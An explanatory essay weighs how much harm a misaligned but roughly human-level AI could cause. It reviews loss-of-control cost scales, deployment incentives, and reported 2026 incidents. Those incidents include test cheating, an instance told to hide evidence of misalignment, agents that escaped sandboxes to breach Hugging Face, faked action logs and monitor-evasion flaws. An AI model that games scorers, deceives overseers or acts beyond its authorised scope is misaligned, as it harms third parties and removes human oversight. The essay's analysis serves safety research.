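# Would misaligned human-level AI cause widespread harm?

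## What the question asks, and how harm is graded

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of its literature concerns loss of control, where people can no longer direct an AI system or switch it off. The best-known arguments are about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of intellectual work. Several AI companies have a nearer goal, a system about as able as a skilled person. If such a system had goals that its makers did not intend, and nobody ever gained reliable control of it, how much harm would follow? Could the harm be widespread without a takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will?

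### The terms

Human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual task a skilled person can do from a computer, without being far better than people at all of them. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, defines it in nearly the same way, as AI that does most cognitive work as well as humans, which would include most of the valuable work that people do remotely.

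"Human-level" is a rough label. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of current systems "jagged", because the same system can excel at a hard task and fail at an easy one. AI that reached human level overall would probably be well above it in some skills and below it in others. So the label is very little help in judging an argument that depends on one particular skill, such as breaking into computers.

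A misaligned system pursues objectives that its developers or users did not intend. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes two ways training can produce such a system. Both arise in reinforcement learning, where a system tries a task many times and a reward signal adjusts its behaviour. First, the reward may be slightly wrong, so that the system can earn a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, developers rewarded a boat-racing system for in-game points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points and never won the race. Second, the system may learn a goal that fits only the situations it met in training, even if the reward is right. One system learned to collect shields in a game with monsters, and kept collecting them in a game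 without monsters.

A system is controlled if people keep it within limits that they can enforce, whatever its own objectives are. Alignment and control are therefore separate properties, and a system can have either without the other. Take an AI that runs the computer network of a hospital chain:

- Aligned and controlled: it keeps the network running as the hospitals intended, and the staff can revoke its access at any time.
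- Aligned and uncontrolled: it does the same good work, but the staff have lost the only credentials that would let them shut it out. Patients notice nothing.
- Misaligned and controlled: training has taught it to reduce the number of reported faults, so it tries to delete fault reports. A technician reviews every change before it takes effect, and rejects this one.
- Misaligned and uncontrolled: it deletes the reports, and it has changed the administrators' passwords so that nobody can undo the deletion.

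The question is about the hospital system in the last case, scaled up to do any job a person can do at a computer. Control may be partial or temporary, but it is never complete.

### What is left without superintelligence

The usual argument for catastrophe starts from power-seeking, which means gaining resources, access or protection from shutdown because these help with almost any goal. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose only aim is to prove theorems, which could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing. But an AI that wants power may not be able to get it, so proponents usually also assume that the AI is superintelligent. A system far cleverer than people might invent new weapons, make a fortune on the stock market, or mislead whole populations.

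Without superhuman ability, two routes to power remain in Bales and colleagues' account. Software is easy to copy, so many copies of a capable system might cooperate. People might also hand over power voluntarily because the systems are useful, as a military might give AI control of its drones. Restricting the question to human-level AI weakens the argument, because each proposed disaster has to be something that a competent person, or a large body of competent people, could bring about. It also makes the question easier to study, because there is a long record of what competent people can and cannot do.

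AI might not stay at human level for long. Many writers expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable, and they see human-level systems mainly as a step towards stronger ones. Any harm done by human-level systems would still count, and it would come before any harm done by their successors.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise an objection that applies particularly to human-level systems: an AI with general intelligence like ours could reflect on its goals and revise them, so it would probably not keep an arbitrary and destructive one. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. This reply seems right, though limited. Even if the objection succeeded, it would give us reason to think a misaligned system is less likely to exist,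 but little reassurance to anyone who already had one.

### When control counts as lost

Loss of control has no agreed definition, and two official texts with broad backing differ on where it begins. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report sets a much higher threshold, requiring that systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

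Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, illustrate how far apart these definitions are with a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. On a literal reading of the EU wording, this was loss of control because nobody could "reliably direct" the agent, but on the Safety Report's wording it was not, because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters of the EU Code meant to include such cases, since the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk with a "significant impact on the Union market". *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, accepts that a chatbot bypassing one of its guardrails technically counts, and treats loss of control as a matter of degree.

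A scale of degrees is more useful for asking how much harm would follow, and Stix and colleagues built one by reviewing 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios that included a step-by-step explanation of how an AI system could bring about some outcome and that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described an outcome specific enough for the reviewers to estimate its cost. They used cost as a proxy for both severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun).

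The result is a scale with three degrees:

- Deviation: an AI system leaves its limits and does minor harm that is easily contained. Besides the wiped database, Stix and colleagues give the case of OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase without the user's consent when its instructions were only to find the cheapest option.
- Bounded loss of control: the event does great damage and is hard and costly, but possible, to contain.
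- Strict loss of control: the event is of the greatest severity and nobody can ever reverse it. Human extinction is the standard example.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion. They took the figure from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. They could have drawn the line lower, since the same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. They found no figure in the literature for the upper boundary and placed it for illustration.

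### Twelve scenarios and their prices

Stix and colleagues give a range of costs from $30 billion to $550 trillion, though the lowest cost in their appendix is $3 billion. They plotted the costs on a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula 100 × log(cost in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion), which puts the $1.4 billion line at 62. The positions in the table use the same formula.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Basis of the estimate | Position (0–100) |
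|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacks financial systems and steals billions | $3 billion | The sum in the story | 64 |
| Email assistant makes its users anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | Medical costs if anxiety disorders rise by one percentage point among US adults | 66 |
| Grid-management AIs impose blackouts | $2.3 trillion | 5–15% of EU and US electricity demand unmet for three months | 84 |
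| Military AIs escalate a clash between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | Published estimates for a conflict over Taiwan | 86 |
| Security AI locks administrators out of US infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole country | 89 |
| AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | Cost of COVID-19 | 89 |
| People have to shut down a web of automated production | $16.7 trillion | Fall in world output in the Great Depression | 90 |
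| AI releases a highly lethal virus | $120 trillion | Deaths of 25–35% of humanity, at $50,000 a life | 96 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | Average of world wealth and an older estimate of $600 trillion | 100 |

All 12 scenarios lie above the $1.4 billion line. Eight describe bounded harm and four describe extinction. Stix and colleagues conclude that researchers do not use "loss of control" for small incidents. That is a fair finding about usage, but it is almost no evidence of what a misaligned system would do, because people don't write detailed scenarios about trivial failures. The 28 scenarios that dropped out at the last step did so because they were vague, which doesn't show that they were mild. Extinction scenarios pass easily because extinction is the simplest outcome to put a price on, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

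The table also has a gap between $6.3 billion and $2.3 trillion, a factor of more than 300, because no scenario in the literature that could be costed falls in that range. Very large real disasters do, such as Hurricane Maria, which did about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico. This may well be the most relevant part of the scale for AI without superhuman abilities.

Not all of the 12 scenarios need superintelligence. The $120 trillion virus does, as described, because the attacker is a superintelligent system. "Not Just Superintelligence", an essay by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, describes three that don't: the blackouts, the clash with China and the infrastructure lockout. They cost between $2.3 trillion and $13.3 trillion, and in each of them people put the AI in charge of something dangerous before anything goes wrong. The clash with China is an awkward fit for the question because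 it starts when an AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from what they call pure malfunction, where a system simply stops working as intended, and a misreading looks more like a malfunction.

### Where the scale fails

Severity and persistence are different ideas, but Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both. Every point on their graph therefore lies on the diagonal, so the graph shows only one dimension of data. They argue that the two are nearly equivalent for these particular scenarios. That may be true for extinction, but severity and persistence clearly differ for the email assistant, where the damage is modest by the standards of the table and the pattern takes years for everyone to notice.

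*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) restates the degrees as combinations of severity and persistence. Deviation is low on both, bounded loss of control is severe but not persistent, and strict loss of control is both severe and persistent. The scheme has no name for harm that is mild but persistent, which is an unfortunate omission when a system is never brought under control.

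A second problem is that the scale grades each event separately. Ten thousand incidents at $1 million each would cost $10 billion, yet each would count as a deviation. A human-level system running in many places at once could cause widespread harm this way.

The dollar figures at the top of the scale also deserve little trust, though the order of the scenarios is more credible than the gaps between them. At $50,000 a life, the $600 trillion estimate for extinction implies 12 billion deaths, but the virus scenario assumes a world population of 8 billion. The final figure makes extinction about four and a half times as bad as the death of roughly two billion people or more, a ratio that anyone who cares about future generations will find far too small.

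The review's most serious gap is its omission of permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose for good the ability to decide their future. Stix and colleagues excluded this outcome as too uncertain. Yet two of their four extinction cases come from works by Leonard Dung and Joseph Carlsmith whose arguments are about disempowerment. Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form it would take, while Carlsmith calls extinction only "one salient route". Stix and colleagues also describe their upper boundary as the point where humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense, which is nearly a definition of disempowerment.

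Disempowerment needs its own category of harm because money cannot measure it. People with no say in their future might be poor, or they might live in a booming economy. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) records the view that loss of control is a harm in itself, alongside deaths and financial losses. On that view, permanent disempowerment is a disaster even if nobody dies. It could also happen without a takeover, if people gave up their power gradually.

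### The chain from misalignment to harm

A misaligned human-level system can do great damage on its own initiative only if four conditions hold. Someone has to deploy it, and it has to act on its own goals where they conflict with what its users want. It also needs the means to do damage, such as skills, access, money or large numbers, and people have to fail to stop it in time. Bales and colleagues break down the case for catastrophe in a similar way, asking why AI systems would seek power, why they would get it, why that would end badly and why anyone would deploy them.

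These steps are not independent, so one cannot simply multiply their probabilities. A system that hides its goals is more likely to find users and is also harder to stop. A hospital that cannot function without its AI has given the AI the means to do damage and is much less willing to switch it off.

Some harms can occur without every step in the chain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial loss of control, where a system deliberately undermines the people in charge, from accidental loss of control, which requires no such intention. People may depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to do without it, or cannot agree to turn it off. Many systems may interact faster than anyone can supervise them. The email assistant in a paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell never sought power or resisted anyone. Its makers measured how much people used it but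 did not think to ask how they felt, and for years hardly anyone knew it was causing harm.

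## Would a misaligned system be put to use?

A misaligned system can't do much damage if nobody runs it. Some well-known sceptics about AI risk expect exactly that, and their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A misaligned system fails visibly at the tasks people give it.
2. Developers don't release a system that visibly fails, and customers don't buy one.
3. So any system in wide use is aligned well enough.

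Human-level AI ought to be the easy case for this argument, because a system without superhuman cunning should be easier to catch out.

### Who makes the argument, and what is right about it

The psychologist Steven Pinker calls the standard stories of misaligned AI "self-refuting" in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). In one such story, a machine floods a town because it was told only to maintain the water level behind a dam. Pinker objects that these stories require engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but can't understand what people meant. He argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker intends and balancing conflicting goals. He expects AI to be tested before use, as other technology has been, and points out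 that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the 20th century.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, relied more on developers' good sense. "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he told a press event in Paris, as Fortune (2023) reported. He also said that year that, at worst, nobody would find a good way to make such systems safe and "we won't deploy them". A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* responded that "we will see the threat and stop" is a different claim from "there is no threat". LeCun's prediction depends on how much warning companies get and how reliably they act on it.

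*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the most careful version of this argument. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations trust a system with consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical work, so an over-literal system would fail long before it could do serious damage. This version assumes that a misaligned system couldn't easily perform well in the less critical work for the wrong reasons, but it doesn't assume that the idea of a clever, misaligned machine is contradictory.

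People who worry about AI accept much of this. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, writes that if developers can't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, we should expect those developers to struggle to make profitable robots, rather than expect lots of robots killing people's cats. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that people can't carry out their plans through an AI unless it is aligned to some degree. Their paper is about AI that is superior to humans at virtually everything, but the point also applies to human-level systems, because nobody pays for an assistant that won't do anything they ask.

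Pinker's argument has a gap, though. Earlier in the same essay, he insists that goals are separate from intelligence: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He uses this against the idea that clever machines would want to dominate us, but it applies just as well to the idea that they would want to help. A system that understands its instructions may still be pursuing something else, just as a con artist understands what his victims want but has other aims. It may do excellent work for as long as that serves its own goal.

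### How training can reward the wrong thing

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* explains how ordinary training could produce such a system. A person asks questions and rewards the answers that seem honest, accurate and helpful. Suppose the person is right about 95 questions out of 100. A system that always tells the truth gets 95 good marks, while one that says whatever the person will believe gets all 100. The training favours the second system, even though the two give the same answer to 95 of the questions.

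Reward hacking can happen in the same way when the grader is a computer program. For example, a company might train a coding assistant on 100 bug reports and give it a point for each repair that passes an automatic test. The assistant might be able to really fix 80 of the bugs and find a trick for 15 of the others, such as looking up the output that the test expects and writing code that just returns it.

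| | Without tricks | With tricks |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs really fixed | 80 | 80 |
| Bugs that only seem fixed | 0 | 15 |
| Training score | 80 | 95 |

Training pushes the assistant towards the right-hand column. A customer who buys it gets 80 good repairs and 15 bad ones that look good. That is a serious fault, but if the best competing product honestly fixes 60 bugs, many customers will tolerate the bad repairs, and some won't notice them.

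Punishing tricks discourages only those that reviewers catch often enough. Suppose an honest failure earns nothing, an undetected trick earns 1 point and a detected trick loses *k* points. If reviewers catch a particular trick with probability *p*, it earns (1 − *p*) − *kp* on average, which is above zero whenever *p* is less than 1/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 4 points, training still rewards any trick that reviewers catch less than one time in five. Harsher penalties eliminate clumsy tricks but leave subtle ones. Karnofsky expects companies to stop the kinds of misbehaviour they can detect and unintentionally reward the rest. Carlsmith gives the example that penalising lies may teach a system to avoid only the lies that people would detect.

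The coding assistant shows that a system can perform well and still have an unintended objective. This doesn't mean that it wants power or plans beyond the next test. In their discussion of reward hacking, Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents trained to maximise a single score to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. The boat that circled for points supports their view, because nobody would use it for racing. The coding assistant fits it less well, because it uses tricks but is also skilled at coding.

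### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol was skilled but cheated a great deal. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that it completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, though it thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect the rate.

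The result depends heavily on how one scores these attempts:

- If they count as failures, which is METR's standard method, the time horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards them, it loses all its data on several informative long tasks. The estimate becomes 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they count as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out.

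METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI released Sol to the public on July 9, about two weeks after METR published the figures.

So Sol's misbehaviour neither made it useless nor kept it off the market. Transformer notes that even on the strict count, it was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The release may still have been sensible. METR believed that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and it thinks that current models' limited abilities do more than their alignment to prevent a catastrophe. But "aligned well enough" only means well enough for a system with Sol's abilities, and a human-level system would need to meet a much higher standard. The test is also a poor guide to how much responsibility a system can handle, because its highest estimate is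 about 24 times its lowest.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's faults were fairly overt and that OpenAI reported them, because this suggests OpenAI would also have noticed something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. This seems reasonable for Sol, but METR adds that it could become *more* worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by Sol to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

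If METR is right, a clean record could come from either a well-aligned system or a misaligned one that is good at hiding its misalignment.

### What companies did in 2026

Sol is one release, and companies have reacted more strongly to more serious faults. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It did so after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for the time being. Its new security standards caused significant costs and delays, and its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to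 the computing needed for the activity it covers.

A second pause came in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of their own research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's statement that agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause.

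Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is the best evidence for LeCun's prediction, since a company saw a fault in a valuable model and chose not to sell it.

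Anthropic moved in the other direction in February, when it rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's decision to pause would therefore depend on how close its rivals are as well as how dangerous its model is.

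Companies sometimes hold back a system that fails visibly. But OpenAI was acting on faults it had found, so its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do with a misaligned system that passed its tests. Its pauses were also short. In August the company said it wanted more evidence of alignment before its largest run, but the changes it reported before the October restart were to software, network access, monitoring and shutdown systems. These changes make an escape harder but don't alter a model's objectives.

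### Why withholding a release doesn't avoid the system

OpenAI had already trained and run GPT-6.1 Astra by the time it shelved the model, because a developer can't find out how a model behaves without running it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and the model that reached the internet in September was a research model. Carlsmith uses the term "unintentional deployment" for cases where a system gets out of a training environment and gains influence in the world without anyone having decided to release it. He would still rather see failures before release than after, because developers usually have better control at that stage. That is fair, but their control is far from complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a broad review of its models' activity, has told more than 100 organisations about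 unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

Companies also use their models internally. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A misaligned model doing that work could cause great harm even if no customers used it.

OpenAI's main protection here is to monitor what its models do. Automated classifiers inspect their activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. On October 22, however, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several vulnerabilities found in a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production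 safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably see this kind of monitoring as one of several layers of defence. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and think defenders have the advantage, because they can examine a system's internals and use AI to detect deception. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control is enough without alignment. That dispute matters less for a system that nobody ever reliably controls, because by assumption nobody could count on monitoring to catch all of its attempts to do harm, though it might catch many.

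### Why a developer might release a system it knows is flawed

Carlsmith also considers developers who know, or strongly suspect, that a system would seek power in some circumstances and deploy it anyway. They may expect to profit before anything goes wrong, or think any misbehaviour would be small and easy to correct.

A company that releases a risky AI system may not bear most of the damage if things go wrong. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, where the emitter gets the benefit and everyone shares the damage. Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects to make $10 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of doing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, twice the profit. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion, and it still expects to come out ahead.

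Competition makes companies more likely to deploy a misaligned system. Working on safety leaves a company less time to make its system more capable, so a company that fears falling behind may accept risks it would otherwise refuse. Its rivals then have a reason to do the same. Some may release a system that falls short of their own standards because they expect a competitor to release a less safe one.

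The risk also grows with the number of developers. If 50 of them each made one release with an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40%. The risks would not be fully independent, since companies use similar methods. But developers differ in how they judge danger, and the ones who most underestimate it are the most likely to go ahead. A careful company can't prevent those releases by holding back its own model.

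Carlsmith illustrates the temptation to use a misaligned system with an imaginary species of chimpanzee, engineered to be much cleverer than people. The chimps can design vaccines and win elections for whoever rewards them with food and entertainment, but they would seize power if that got them more. He thinks some people would use them despite the danger, particularly in a pandemic, and that those who refused would fall behind. Human-level AI would be less capable than the chimps, so the temptation might be weaker. But it could do work that employers already pay people to do, which would make it attractive even without an emergency.

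Carlsmith also acknowledges strong reasons for caution. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Pharmaceutical companies compete hard to be first without racing to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation and legal liability have set a high enough minimum. LeCun likes to compare AI to jet aircraft, which decades of careful engineering made very safe. When he did so in an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, the editors noted that thousands of people had died in the trial and error behind this record. Society survived those errors and could probably survive many errors with human-level AI, so the comparison is fairer here than for superintelligence. But aircraft don't try to look safer than they are, as a misaligned AI might. Airlines also can't fly whatever they like, whereas OpenAI's pause was its own choice, and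 it could choose differently next time, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its pledge.

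## What misaligned AI agents have done so far

During 2026, AI agents broke into several computer systems. An agent is an AI model that can act on its own, such as by running programs or browsing the web, and keeps going until it finishes its task or runs out of budget. None of these agents was a human-level AGI, but they were skilled hackers, some pursued objectives their developers had not intended, and for a while nobody controlled them. They are therefore the best real-world evidence so far of the harm such systems do.

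The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account of the same events. The three were working for METR, Greenblatt on contract from Redwood Research, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices with the records of about 1,300 agents.

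### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. Each agent gets a target program with a known weakness, and passes by using that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments that were supposed to keep them away from the internet and each other.

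Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy (one running instance) of a model. About 95% of those that joined the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that often cheated in METR's tests.

Some of the tasks were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents with solvable tasks had much less reason to look for help.

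### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The agents could all download software from the same internal store, and on July 8 some of them discovered they could leave messages there. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted their flags then and received a perfect score. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they inferred that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running this check, but the agents spent the next few days trying to get round it, which is a good example of how uneven their abilities were.

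The agents organised themselves. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of the work. Some persuaded agents with little remaining budget to run experiments that would give the group information but would probably ruin those agents' own chance of passing. When one agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run early, others told it "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW", and it agreed.

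The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, as the agents hoped to find records in datasets on the site that would reveal how the scorer worked. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials (the keys that give access to an account) exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used credentials like these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get inside its systems. About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues found that these included more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. Less than 13 hours after first running their own code on a Hugging Face server, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's machines.

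At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the attack lost most of its force. Nobody has established why they stopped, but Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

### What the breach cost

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and some private data. They copied some of the private data to public pages on the site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI also reported limited use of four accounts on other services.

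None of these reported losses comes near $1.4 billion, the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control, so by cost the largest known incident of its kind was a deviation. But a deviation is also supposed to be easy to contain, and this one was not. The three-degree scale has no category for an incident that does mild harm but is hard to contain. OpenAI had found and shut down an earlier intrusion in the same store at the start of July, but agents were exchanging messages again about a day after the tests restarted. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

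The cost could have exceeded the threshold in several ways, most obviously if the agents had tampered with a popular model or software package that many other organisations would have downloaded. If 100,000 organisations had each spent $14,000 on cleaning up, the total would have reached $1.4 billion. The agents apparently had no reason to tamper with one, since it would not have helped them pass. However, they came fairly close to altering Hugging Face's own software. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private repository and inaccurately described it as something innocuous, but nobody merged it.

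The harm also depended on the victim. Hugging Face is a technology company with good security staff, and interrupting its work is mostly an inconvenience. The same level of access to a hospital network or payment system would have been much more dangerous, even if the agents were only trying to look around.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

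| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left notes for each other in the software store; some reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw both kinds of activity |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the store | After an alert, staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, replaced the store and restarted the tests |
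| July 8–10 | Set up a new message board, reached the internet and found Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access |
| July 19–20 | Took over more of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and to link its agents to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face stopped the attack about two days after the agents first ran code on its servers. OpenAI didn't begin the investigation that uncovered its own role until July 19, 11 days after agents in the restarted tests reached the internet and 22 days after the alert in June. It learned what had happened partly from Hugging Face. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some stolen credentials revoked and found that this had already been done.

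Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". The failures to act are more worrying than the missed signals, because better alerts would not have prevented them. In June, monitoring produced an alert and staff found the right cause, but they didn't think it was serious. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July.

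Hugging Face wanted to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the hacking commands in its logs. It instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, to help reconstruct about 17,600 actions, a figure that Schneier (2026) quotes from the company's timeline in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Safeguards hindered Hugging Face for at least a few hours but didn't hinder the attackers, because OpenAI had switched the attackers' safeguards off.

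### Why the agents joined in

These models write out their reasoning as they work, so investigators could read why agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted a solution to their task, or records of other attempts.
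- 66 had a broader interest in credentials or shared computing resources.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but they are fairly confident that the agents mainly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. Stealing answers was less important, because many agents already believed that their tasks had no answer.

The agents also knew that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and they took part anyway. This contradicts early coverage by Fortune (2026), which reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may well be right, since an agent can know that it is breaking in without wanting to break anything.

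At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained faked entries, all of them small tests. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer, not a person. That is somewhat reassuring, although a technique that hides an action from a scorer could also hide it from a human reviewer.

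OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the system where the original was stored, copied the software, and was rewarded for a correct answer. OpenAI also found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often during one training run. This is the mechanism described earlier, in which training strengthens any trick that reviewers miss.

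The outside investigation had limits. OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information from the published version, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without telling readers. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, even though copies of Sol had joined the attack, and could not rule out that it misled them. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, the most important thing to know for judging how bad a misaligned human-level system would be.

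### Other incidents

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all during cybersecurity tests that it had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Hindustan Times summarises them:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into another organisation's system and read a user's personal information, after its attempts to abort had failed.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
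- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and then backed off.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems installed.

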